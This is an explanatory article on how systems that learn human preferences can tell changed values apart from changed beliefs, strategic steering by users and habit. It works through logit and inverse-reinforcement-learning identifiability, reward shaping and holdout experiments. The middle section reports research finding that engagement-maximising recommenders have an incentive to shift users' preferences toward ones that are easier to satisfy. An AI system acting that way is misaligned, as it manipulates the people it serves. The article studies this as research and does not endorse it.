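# Telling adapted behavior apart from changed values in systems that learn human preferences

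## What a value learner sees, and what may have changed when behavior shifts

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from choices, ratings or other behavior and then acts on the inference. Recommendation feeds are a familiar example. Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a *revealed preference*, and one the person reports when asked a *stated preference*. Value learners use both, but they rely more on behavior because it is plentiful and can be collected without asking anyone questions.

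People change their behavior once such a system is in use, and it is hard to tell why. A listener who used to play a certain song to the end may start skipping it after ten seconds. She may have learned something about the song or the singer, she may still like the song but want to keep the service from playing more like it, or she may have stopped liking it. The skip looks the same in the log in all three cases, but each calls for a different correction to what the system has learned about her.

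### Three systems and the data they learn from

On a feed, the data are mostly small reactions. TikTok says it fills its For You feed with the videos that have the highest prediction scores, which estimate how likely a user is to interact with each video. The inputs include the videos the user has viewed, liked or shared, and the behavior of other users. Most social media services ask new users to choose friends or accounts to follow, while TikTok starts from implicit signals such as watch time. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues observe in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that this gives users less explicit control. Some feeds now collect stated preferences as well. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, updated in June 2026, describes a page where users can read an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations and ask for more or less of a topic.

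A chat assistant with memory learns from conversation. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new version of this memory, describes a background process that condenses many conversations into a summary of the user. It picks up explicit information, such as an instruction never to mention a certain person again or the remark "I'm vegetarian". It also picks up implicit preferences. For example, a user who lives near San Francisco presumably wants suggestions from that area.

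A robot that works with a person learns largely from movement. Suppose a robot arm hands parts to a worker at an assembly bench. Its sensors can record how she does the job unaided, which of two motions she chooses, and each time she pushes the arm onto another path. The software uses this data to estimate how much she cares about speed, or about the distance between the arm and her face. The general method, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that a person's behavior would serve best. But the worker may adapt too. If she notices that a single push slows the arm for the rest of the shift, she may stop pushing it, even when it comes too close.

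Designers of such systems often make a simplifying assumption that *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) calls *exogeneity*. For recommenders, it means that a user's reaction to an item depends on the item alone and not on the algorithm that picked it. If that holds, a "like" means the same thing under any algorithm, and a platform can use data gathered under one algorithm to train the next. The assumption fails for the worker who has stopped pushing the arm.

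### Values, beliefs and strategic responses

*Values* are how good the outcomes are to the person, apart from what the person believes and how the system will react. *Beliefs about the world* are what the person expects each option to be like or lead to, such as whether the film is funny or whether the shortcut floods in winter. *Beliefs about the system* are what the person thinks the system records and how it will respond. Researchers often fail to separate these. Ashton and Franklin (2022) note in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that researchers use "preferences" for likes and dislikes but also for moods, beliefs and knowledge, so a discussion of changing preferences may be about beliefs.

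A *strategic response* is a choice that someone makes partly for its effect on the system's later behavior. It depends on the person's beliefs about the system, which is why those beliefs should be kept separate from beliefs about the world. Cen and colleagues formalize the difference between strategic and naive users. A platform shows an item Z, the user responds with a behavior B (such as listening for five seconds and clicking "like"), and the user gets a payoff U(Z, B). A *naive user* picks the B with the highest immediate payoff. A *strategic user* picks a rule for behaving that maximizes the expected sum of payoffs over T rounds, given the algorithm A that the user believes the platform runs. When only one round is left, the two users behave identically.

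Cen and colleagues give the example of a user who would enjoy a cat video but fears a flood of them. Suppose watching is worth 3 to her now and skipping is worth 0. She believes that if she watches, her next ten videos will all be cats, worth 1 each by then, and that if she skips, she will get a mixture worth 2 each. Watching totals 13 and skipping totals 20, so she skips a video that she wants to see. Suppose she then comes to believe that what she watches doesn't affect what the platform shows her. She now expects the mixture either way, so watching totals 23 and skipping totals 20. She watches the video, though her values and her beliefs about cat videos haven't changed.

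In this model, a change in beliefs about the system alters behavior only in people who look ahead, so a naive user who understands the algorithm perfectly acts as before. The beliefs need not be true, and a user can spend months trying to steer a feed by a rule that the platform never used.

Many users behave strategically to get better recommendations, so they are not necessarily the platform's adversaries. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) shows that strategic behavior can help a platform as well as harm it. The harm appears when the platform reuses the data for another purpose, such as training a different algorithm, because users adapted their behavior to the old one.

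Users' beliefs about the system can also change on a particular date, for reasons an investigator can look up. Instagram's summary of topics and a publicly documented ranking rule both give users new evidence of what the system infers. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that temporary chats don't use memory and aren't used for training. A person who believes this can ask about a medical worry in a temporary chat to keep it out of the record. If health questions then disappear from her ordinary chats, her interest in health may not have changed.

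Everyday cases of the three explanations look like this.

*Changed beliefs about the world.* A shopper has bought the same sunscreen for years, reads that it failed an independent test, and stops. She still wants to avoid sunburn. A shopping app that treats the change as a loss of interest in sunscreen will stop showing her any, just when she needs a better one. The app should keep its estimate of her values and revise its estimate of what she expects from that product. If the report was mistaken, she needs accurate information.

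*Strategic response.* In an example from Cen and colleagues, a Spotify user skips a "guilty pleasure" song that he likes because he worries that the service will recommend too many similar ones. A system that takes the skip literally infers that he dislikes the song. The reverse error can occur when a TikTok user "hearts" a dull video to see more from a creator she likes, and the system wrongly learns that she likes dull videos. In such cases, the system needs to give the signal less weight, or the user needs a better way to say what he or she wants.

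*Changed values.* Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. Suppose that after a year he does, though he has learned nothing new about mushrooms and isn't trying to influence an algorithm. A meal planner that dismisses his new orders as noise, or as an attempt to steer it, will keep leaving mushrooms out, based on learned values that are now out of date. Whether a system should follow every such change is a separate question, since people welcome some changes in themselves and regret others.

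### Causes to rule out first

Some shifts in the data have nothing to do with any of this, and checking for them is cheap.

The first thing to check is whether behavior changed at all, because a system that keeps learning can revise its picture of a person who has done nothing new. According to Ashton and Franklin, it becomes difficult to know whether a recommender has learned about its users, whether the users have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Raw logs of what people did are a better starting point than the system's estimates of what they like.

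Behavior can also shift because the options change, and a feed's options change for reasons outside the user's control. TikTok's ranking takes account of what others do, so one person's feed can change because strangers changed their habits. Someone may spend less time on cooking videos only because the feed contains fewer of them. Dividing the time spent by the number of cooking videos shown helps a little, but not if the remaining videos are worse.

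Average behavior can also shift through attrition, when some users leave. Take 1,000 people, half of whom watch 40 minutes of sport a day and half 10, for an average of 25. If half of the light viewers leave the service, the average among those who remain rises by a fifth, to 30 minutes, although no one is watching more. Comparing the same people at both dates removes this effect, but those who stayed may differ from those who left in how they would have changed. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements*, a paper on how people's interactions with chatbots develop over months, that controlled trials with scheduled sessions also lose participants. They add that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may talk differently from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes.

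Lastly, behavior can shift because of events outside the system. Ice cream sales fall in October, for example. OpenAI gives an example from chat: a user asks for dinner in Singapore, flies home, and later asks for takeout, and an assistant with a stale memory suggests places in Singapore. Only the city has changed, and the user still wants the same things from a dinner. Other events may change the user's values. Mitchell and colleagues observe that over months a user's higher-level goals can shift with age, personality and circumstances, and that outside events confound any interpretation of field data. A new parent's values may well have changed for reasons unrelated to the feed. Keeping a calendar of holidays, product launches and news with the logs from the start would help identify such events.

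### Habit

Habit, the repetition of an earlier choice without weighing the options again, fits none of the three explanations neatly. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) explains it as a way to save the time and effort of deciding. In its model, a consumer buys one unit of a good at regular intervals, and each search for the best price costs C. The price p found by a search then rises by a fraction δ with each further purchase from the same seller. The cheapest plan is to search once every r purchases, where r is approximately √(2C/δp). If a search takes $2 worth of time, the good costs $10 and the price rises by 1% per purchase, the consumer should search about every sixth time and otherwise return to the same seller.

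On this account, a habit preserves behavior that once had a reason. The Spotify user who skipped his guilty pleasure to steer the service may keep skipping it after he moves to a service that he knows ignores skips. Neither his current beliefs about the system nor his values then explain the skip. Habit also delays real responses. When a change in circumstances looks temporary, relearning isn't worth the effort, and people carry on as before. So a person may change her mind without changing her behavior, or keep up a new behavior after its cause has gone without having changed her values. Ashton and Franklin stress that behavior and preference each affect the other, so a person may come to like what she first did for some other reason.

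### Whether values change at all

Stigler and Becker's larger claim would rule out changed values as an explanation for changed behavior. They propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that an economist who sees behavior change should keep looking for a change in prices, incomes, information or skill.

In their account, people value what they produce by combining purchases with time and skill, such as the appreciation of music, rather than the purchases themselves, such as a record or a face cream. Someone who listens to good music becomes a better listener, so each further hour yields more appreciation. Each unit of appreciation then costs less, and the person consumes more of it, though the underlying taste stayed constant. Advertising also lowers the effective price, by leading buyers to believe, correctly or not, that they get more out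 of each unit. A $10 cream that seems a quarter more effective is in effect an $8 cream, and sales rise as they would after a price cut. In the terms used above, most of what looks like a change in values would be a change in beliefs about the world or in ability.

Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly. They defend it as the more productive assumption because a change in tastes can explain anything, whereas the theory of demand constrains explanations based on prices and incomes. Their own approach is open to the same objection to some extent, since nobody observes a listener's stock of musical skill directly and an analyst can always assume a little more of it. Whether values have changed also depends on which valuation is measured. If a year of recommendations has taught someone to enjoy jazz, she values a jazz record more than she did, but the value she places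 on musical pleasure may not have changed. Anyone investigating a shift has to decide which of the two the system is supposed to learn before asking whether it changed.

Others argue that systems do change what people want. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whom Stigler and Becker were answering, held that the central function of advertising is to create desires. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that any recommender has some influence on preferences, and that one that maximizes long-run engagement has an incentive to move users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. In their simulations, a recommender of that kind drove users' preferences to a single spot, and one that optimized only for the next click did so to a lesser degree. The simulated users followed a model in which preferences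 shift, so the result shows what a recommender would do to people whose preferences work that way. Carroll and colleagues wrote that no one had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

The models differ on this point. Cen and colleagues hold U fixed and let behavior vary with what the user believes about the algorithm. Carroll and colleagues let preferences change over time and assume that users choose according to their current preferences, without considering what the feed will show later. An analyst who fitted Carroll's model to a strategic listener's log would record a shift in preferences, while one who fitted Cen's model to a listener whose tastes had changed would have to attribute the change to her beliefs about the algorithm.

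## Why behavior alone cannot show which of the three changed

Suppose a meal service sends a customer one dinner suggestion each evening, which she accepts or declines. At first the suggestions come from a fixed rotation, and she accepts 50% of the spicy dishes. The company then replaces the rotation with an assistant that learns from her answers, and three months later she accepts 73%. The dishes and prices are the same, and nothing else in her life explains the difference. The company wants to know whether the assistant should now record that she likes spicy food more than she did.

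### The logit model

The customer doesn't give the same answer every evening, so a model of her behavior needs some room for chance. Economists and machine-learning researchers commonly use the *logit model*. Each option has a value to her, and each evening a random shock, which she feels but nobody else observes, pushes that value up or down. She takes whichever option comes out ahead. Let D be the value of accepting minus the value of declining, and let σ be the size of the shocks, or the noise. If the shocks follow a distribution that statisticians call type 1 extreme value, the chance that she accepts is

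P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/σ)).

The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of declining. They are easier to work with because they equal D/σ. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance.

We take σ to be 1 for now. Before the assistant arrived, the customer accepted spicy dishes as often as she declined them, so D was 0. Now she accepts 73 times for every 27 times she declines. The odds are about 2.7 and the log-odds are about 1, so D is about 1. Accepting a spicy dish, relative to declining it, is now worth about one unit more to her than before.

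### Three accounts that fit exactly

D covers everything that affects her answer, including how much she likes the dish, what she thinks it will do for her, and what she thinks the assistant will do next. In each of the following accounts, D rises from 0 to 1.

| Account | Taste | Expected health benefit | Effect on later suggestions | D | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
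| Her taste changed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Her belief about the food changed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| She is steering the assistant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

In the taste account, she has come to enjoy spicy food more. In the health account, she enjoys it as much as before, but a friend has wrongly told her that spicy dishes are healthier, and she values that benefit at 1. In the steering account, she thinks that if she declines a spicy dish, the assistant will send only mild ones later, and keeping variety is worth 1 to her.

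These accounts are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they predict the same data. Ten thousand more evenings would give the company a more precise figure for her acceptance rate, but all three accounts predict the same rate. Mixtures of the three fit the data equally well. Her taste could have risen by 2 while she holds back by 1 to avoid being offered too many curries, or it could have fallen by 1 while steering adds 2. The company therefore can't tell from the log whether her taste for spicy food went up or down.

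As in the earlier examples, each explanation calls for a different correction. If her taste changed, she needs more spicy dishes. If she is mistaken about her health, she needs accurate information. If she is steering, she needs assurance that she won't lose the variety after one refusal. An experiment that changes one belief at a time can separate these parts of the shift, but it needs new data of a different kind.

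### Less noise can look like stronger taste

The accounts above assume that the noise stayed the same. Suppose another customer accepts 62% of spicy dishes (log-odds of 0.5). If the noise then halves, the log-odds double to 1 and she accepts 73%, although she values the dishes as before. The noise could fall because the app shows clearer descriptions or because she no longer answers in a hurry. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer travelers' preferences from their routes, notes that rescaling the rewards can leave observable behavior unchanged when the noise is rescaled to match.

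A fall in noise can't explain the first customer's shift, because she started at 50%, and dividing log-odds of 0 by a smaller σ still gives 0. For customers who started elsewhere, an investigator can check the customer's other dishes. A general fall in noise pushes every acceptance rate away from 50%, so a dish the customer used to accept 38% of the time would drop to 27%. If only the acceptance rates for spicy dishes changed, a general fall in noise explains the shift poorly.

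Even the source of the noise is ambiguous. Economists usually treat it as passing tastes that the observer can't see, such as a craving for curry. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the person varies her choices on purpose because she values some randomness in them. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities when their noise scales match, so no record of choices can show which is correct.

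### The general result

The ambiguity is much larger when choices have consequences for later ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. In both fields, a person is in some *state* s (for example, the assistant is currently offering a varied menu) and takes an *action* a, such as declining tonight's dish. Three ingredients determine what she does:

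- The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one.
- The reward r(s, a) is what the action is worth to her right away.
- Her beliefs p(s′|s, a) are the chances that she assigns to each possible next state s′. They cover what she expects of the world and what she expects of the system.

Together these produce her *policy* π(a|s), the probability that she takes each action in each state. Unlimited data on her choices could reveal at most this policy. *Identification* is the question of whether the investigator can work backwards from the policy to a single set of ingredients.

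Working backwards starts from the same log-odds as in the dinner example. The total value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ V(s′) p(s′|s, a),

where V(s′) is how well she expects to do from the next state onward and the sum runs over all possible next states. The log-odds between two actions equal the difference between their Q values, again with the noise set to 1. The data thus fix the differences in Q within each state. They don't fix the level of Q, or how much of a difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future.

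Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns for |S| states and |A| actions, covering the discount factor, rewards and beliefs about the next state. The policy contains only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is 1 discount factor, 10 rewards and 200 beliefs, or 211 unknowns, against 10 numbers from the data. The formula leaves out the reward for one reference action in each state, and including those 10 rewards brings the total to 221. Beliefs about the next state must add up to 1 for each state and action, so 20 of the 200 follow from the rest, which leaves 201 unknowns.

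Most of them are beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a paper on predicting the choices of AI systems, also treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from its behavior. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model omits. If the dinner assistant has no variable for what the customer thinks is healthy, it will record her mistake about chili as a love of chili.

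### Reward shaping

Suppose the investigator somehow knows β and all the beliefs. The rewards are still not fixed. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that exactly one free number per state remains. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 20 rewards and 10 observed probabilities, so 10 rewards' worth of freedom is left over. Rawat and Rust write the whole family of equivalent rewards as

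r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s),

where h assigns any number at all to each state. Machine-learning researchers call this *potential-based reward shaping*.

In each state, the formula subtracts h(s) from the person's reward and adds the next state's h, discounted by β. When she reaches the next state, the formula subtracts its h, which cancels the earlier addition. Over a lifetime of choices, everything cancels except the first subtraction, which doesn't depend on anything she does. The formula therefore changes the value of all her plans by the same amount, and she behaves as before.

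Reward shaping connects two of the accounts of the dinner customer. In the steering account, with β = 0.8, she believes that accepting a spicy dish keeps the menu varied and that declining it makes the menu mild. From tomorrow on, a varied menu is worth 1.25 more to her than a mild one, which makes it worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 more today. Tonight's dish itself is worth 0 whether she accepts it or not. If h is 1.25 for the varied menu and 0 for the mild one, the reward for accepting becomes 0 + 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the reward for declining becomes 0 + 0 − 1.25 = −1.25. The immediate reward for accepting is now 1 higher than the reward for declining. The shaping also lowers the value of each state by h, which removes the varied menu's advantage of 1.25. These shaped rewards describe someone who likes spicy food and doesn't care what the assistant sends later. A customer with these rewards accepts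 73% of the time, the same rate as the customer who is steering.

The two descriptions predict different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose the company stops using refusals to choose the menu, and the customer knows it. If she was steering, she no longer has a reason to, and her acceptance rate is 50%. The shaped rewards are still −0.25 and −1.25, so they predict 73%. The deposits canceled only because the analyst calculated the advances with her old beliefs. Under new beliefs, the advances no longer match the payments that follow. Rawat and Rust state the general rule that rewards equivalent under one set of transition probabilities predict different behavior under another. This is a serious problem for a value learner, because it uses what it has learned to change what people see next.

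One member of the family can be computed from a behavior log alone. If the analyst sets each reward to the logarithm of the action's probability, the rewards fit the data perfectly, whatever the person was doing. For the dinner customer, that gives about −0.31 for accepting and −1.31 for declining. An analyst would infer these rewards by assuming that the person never looks ahead, so that every choice reflects only immediate taste. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make that assumption. In the terms used earlier, these methods assume a naive user, and a system built on them will record the steering customer as loving spicy food.

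### Preferences and irrationality

All of this assumes that people choose well, apart from noise, given their values and beliefs, but they often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and ask what behavior can then reveal. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns her rewards into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the actions has to infer both.

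Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behavior no matter what rewards it receives. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also cite a result that, whatever policy a system follows on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

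Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they argue that it favors the wrong answers. Three absurd explanations are almost as short as any explanation could be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner simply carries out the behavior.
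- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and she does it.
- She wants to avoid doing whatever she does, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

A program for any of these needs the behavior itself plus a few extra lines. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation has to contain more, because it also specifies which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible explanation of their behavior would need to include the size of that bias and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

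Reversing both the preferences and the way of choosing in an explanation gives another explanation of about the same length that fits the same behavior. The dinner customer would order the same food whether she liked spicy food and picked what she liked, or disliked it and reliably picked what she disliked.

The paper's appendix describes a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand. Her opponent Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and trust her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, because he seems confident, that he will win. In this hand the two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect how she reached the decision might be able to tell which goal she had, but only after working out what each part of the process stood for. In ordinary life we would watch what she does in other hands,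 but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many assumptions when we judge others.

Another appendix deals with people whom a system has influenced, for example through manipulative ads. After the influence, the person acts differently, and several explanations fit her behavior. She may be fully rational, with values that favor the new behavior in the new circumstances. Her values may be unchanged, and the system may have pushed her into acting against them. Or she may have lost control of her choices and still, by coincidence, do what her new values favor. Of the combinations the appendix considers, her behavior rules out only the one in which she is rational throughout and her values never changed, because that combination predicts no change in what she does.

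#### Replies to the argument

Critics have focused on the claim that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves present as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The critics object that the evidence shows only that a sensible explanation is complicated, not that it is more complicated than the behavior. Human behavior is complicated too. If it comes from values and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces it may contain both. The absurd explanations would then have to include the sensible one to generate the behavior, so they would be slightly longer.

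Critics add that the same reasoning would count against physics. Any history of the universe fits "laws" that simply list everything that happened, yet physicists find simplicity a good guide. The argument's defenders answer that the aims differ, since physicists want to predict, and all the explanations of a person predict her behavior equally well. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction. We may treat a person as having beliefs and desires to predict what she will do, or to find out what she wants so that we can satisfy it, and an approach that works for one purpose may not work for the other.

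The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, though the result is weaker than it sounds because two explanations of "comparable" length can differ greatly in probability. Under the standard way of turning program length into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. Still, the critics lack a reason to expect the shorter explanation to be right.

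Some critics also say that people's statements are evidence. A person who says she ought to be exercising instead of watching television has told us something about which of her actions are mistakes. Defenders reply that speaking is also behavior, and that an observer must assume something about when people are sincere and know what they value.

The dispute about simplicity remains open, but an investigator doesn't need to settle it, because the critics don't contest the one-line proof that behavior fits any values unless one assumes something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They think that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. It is reasonable to assume that the dinner customer doesn't systematically choose the food she likes less. It is much less obvious that she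 weighs tonight against next week consistently. The second assumption directly affects the steering account, so the investigator should write it down.

### What restores identification

Researchers get around these results by adding information that the log doesn't contain.

**Known beliefs.** Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies of events, so an analyst can estimate the beliefs from data on what happened. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. In the dinner example, it would rule out the health account in advance, because that account depends on a mistaken belief. It would also rule out a customer who steers by a rule the assistant never followed.

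Conversely, an analyst who knows the rewards can infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which winning a game counts as 1 and losing it as 0. Given these rewards and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. Few users of a feed or an assistant have goals this clear.

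An analyst can recover rewards from behavior if she knows the person's discount factor and beliefs, and the reward of one action, the *anchor*, in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that leaves 10 unknown rewards and 10 observed probabilities. She first uses the anchor's reward and the observed probabilities to calculate the anchor's Q values. The log-odds then give the Q values of the other actions. Finally, she subtracts the discounted future value from each Q value to get the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction that used quitting as the anchor, on the assumption that a reader who stops gets a reward of 0 from then on.

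Rawat and Rust warn that the choice of anchor is "far from innocuous". If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly, but its estimated rewards are wrong and its predictions may be too. Suppose the dinner service uses declining as its anchor, assuming that the customer then cooks for herself and that this is always worth 0. If her oven breaks and cooking becomes worth −1, her acceptance rate for spicy dishes rises from 50% to 73%, and the model's estimated reward for spicy food rises even though her taste hasn't changed. The broken oven would also raise her acceptance of mild dishes, so comparing the two kinds would reveal this particular error.

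Cao and colleagues prove that a person's rewards can be recovered, up to adding a constant, from their policies in two environments that differ enough in what each action leads to or in how far ahead the person looks. Many different rewards can explain the policy in one environment, but the true rewards must explain the policies in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. The rewards cannot be recovered if they can be shaped one way for the first environment and another way for the second with identical results.

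The original condition is difficult to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. The analyst builds a matrix with |A||S| rows and 2|S| columns from the discount factors and transition probabilities of both environments. The rewards are identified up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix, the number of its independent columns, is 2|S| − 1. For 10 states and 2 actions, that is a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 19. Small errors in estimated probabilities can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues provide a separate condition for that case.

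They also prove that no number of environments is enough if some part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the person's actions and of the rest of the state. At least some of what remains unknown is harmless. If the dinner customer enjoys rainy evenings more than dry ones, whatever she eats, her choices will never show it, but the assistant doesn't need to know it to pick a dish. Investigators often don't need full identification. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which data from two environments are enough to find the best behavior in a third, even when the rewards are not fully known.

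### Why before-and-after data are not enough

A company that has just deployed an assistant seems to have two environments already, because a customer's refusals began to affect later suggestions only after deployment. She made many choices both before and after, so it may seem that the company can apply the theorem to infer her values.

But the theorem requires the same rewards in both environments. Cao and colleagues state it for "the same reward", and Rolland and colleagues assume that both people they observe act optimally for the same reward function. The theorem cannot show whether a person's values changed between the two periods, because it assumes they did not.

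Leaving aside the health account in the dinner example, D was 0 before deployment, when there was no steering. Afterwards, taste and steering add up to 1. An analyst who assumes that taste stayed the same must attribute the whole rise to steering, even if the customer had never thought about the assistant's reactions and had simply come to love chili. An analyst who assumes that the customer is a naive user would attribute the whole rise to taste with equal confidence.

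Before-and-after data can still show that something is wrong with the assumptions. When people choose among more than two options, the data give more equations than are needed to find a common set of rewards. With 10 states and 5 possible actions, Rolland and colleagues' set-up gives 50 equations, and 19 of them are enough to determine everything but the constant. The other 31 are checks. If no single set of rewards satisfies them all, either the values changed or the analyst was wrong about something else, such as the person's beliefs or how far ahead she looks. The analyst can't tell which from the failure alone, and a change in values could also happen to pass the checks.

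The assumption of fixed values is easier to defend when the two environments are closer together in time. Over a few days, a person may learn that the assistant ignores refusals, but she is unlikely to acquire a taste for chili. Randomly assigning users to the two environments and observing both during the same weeks also helps, because the season, the news and changes in users' lives then affect both groups alike.

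## Comparing users with and without the adaptive system

When the meal service launched its assistant, it could have kept a randomly chosen group of customers on the old fixed rotation. A control group like this, which does not get the adaptive system, is called a *holdout*. Outside events would affect both groups alike, so any difference that developed between them would come from the assistant or from chance.

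Large platforms already keep such groups. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explains that companies such as Facebook run thousands of *A/B tests*, which show randomly chosen groups different versions of a product. They also keep one group, called a *holdout group*, out of all the tests to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes. Collis used Facebook's holdout group to study how ads affect people over nine years.

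### Setting up a holdout

The investigator has to decide what the control group gets instead, because that determines what the comparison measures.

- **No system.** The company sends these customers no suggestions at all. The comparison then covers everything the service does for people, but it says little about a shift in answers, because the control group has no suggestions to answer.
- **A fixed rule.** Examples are the dinner rotation and a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The comparison covers both the learning and the different options that people see because of it.
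- **A frozen model.** The control group gets the assistant as it was on launch day, and it learns nothing more. The two groups see similar options at first, so the comparison comes closer to the effect of continued learning. But a customer who thinks the frozen assistant is still learning may go on steering it.

What people believe about their group therefore matters as much as the treatment they receive. If the company advertises "an assistant that learns your tastes" to everyone, some customers on the fixed rotation may start declining dishes strategically, even though their choices don't affect the menu. The investigator should record what each group was told.

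Researchers should assign people to the groups with and without the system before anyone uses it. Someone who has used it for a year has probably adapted to it, so taking it away from her shows the effect of losing it, which may differ from the effect of getting it.

The groups also have to stay separate. Many websites recognize visitors by cookies, small files in the browser that a visitor can delete. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on estimating long-term effects from experiments, warns that people who reset their cookies move at random between groups, which biases estimates of what users have learned. Signed-in accounts avoid most of this problem. An *A/A test*, in which both groups get the same version for a week or two before the system starts, also helps, because a difference at that stage points to a fault in the assignment.

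How long to run the experiment depends on how fast people adapt. Suppose their behavior covers half the remaining distance to its new level every 30 days. A two-week trial would measure 28% of the eventual change, a seven-week trial 68%, and a 90-day trial 88%. Nobody knows the speed in advance, so the investigator should plot the difference between the groups each week and continue the trial until the difference levels off.

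The size of the groups depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If each person gives one yes-or-no answer, a common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates near p. Around a rate of 50%, detecting a difference of five percentage points requires about 1,600 people per group, and detecting a difference of one point requires about 40,000.

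The log should record what each person was offered, what she did, and when she left, if she did. It should also record anything that outlasts a single choice, such as followed accounts, saved settings and written instructions to the assistant. The most useful addition is a small set of identical test items shown to both groups. For example, an assistant that learns which curries a customer likes will offer her better curries, so she will accept spicy food more often even if her taste stays the same. If both groups also see the same ten randomly chosen dishes each month, the investigator can compare their responses to those dishes.

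### What the comparison settles

Suppose both groups accept 50% of spicy dishes in spring. By autumn, customers with the assistant accept 73% and customers on the rotation accept 55%. Cold weather or a food trend may explain the five-point rise in the rotation group. Chance aside, the assistant caused the other 18 points of the rise among its customers. Without the holdout, the company would have credited the assistant with all 23 points.

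The holdout also rules out some explanations. In the earlier health account, a friend wrongly told the customer that spicy dishes are healthy. Customers on the rotation would hear such rumors too, so the rumors would raise acceptance in both groups and couldn't explain the 18-point difference between them. The assistant could still have changed people's beliefs about the food, for instance by praising the health benefits of chili in its descriptions.

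The 18-point difference could still come from changed tastes, changed beliefs about the food, or steering. Randomly assigning people to the assistant changes everything about their experience that the assistant affects, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

The result is also an average. Half of the customers might have raised their acceptance rate by 36 points while the other half didn't change. A few customers' rates could also have fallen. A value learner has to decide what to record about one person, but the holdout shows only the assistant's average effect on people like her.

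### Taking the learning away

A *withdrawal test* adds a second random assignment after people have adapted. The company turns off the system, or only its learning, for part of the treated group and checks whether their behavior returns to that of the holdout. Turning off only the learning is better where possible, because turning off the whole system also changes the options people have.

The causes of a shift should respond differently, and for strategic responses the result depends on whether people know that the learning has stopped.

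| Cause of the shift | Learning stops and users don't know | Learning stops and users know it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic response | Continues until they notice | Fades, unless it has become a habit |
| Changed beliefs about the world | Continues until they get new evidence | The same |
| Changed values | Continues, perhaps weakening over time | The same |
| Habit | Continues for a while | The same, unless the news makes them reconsider |

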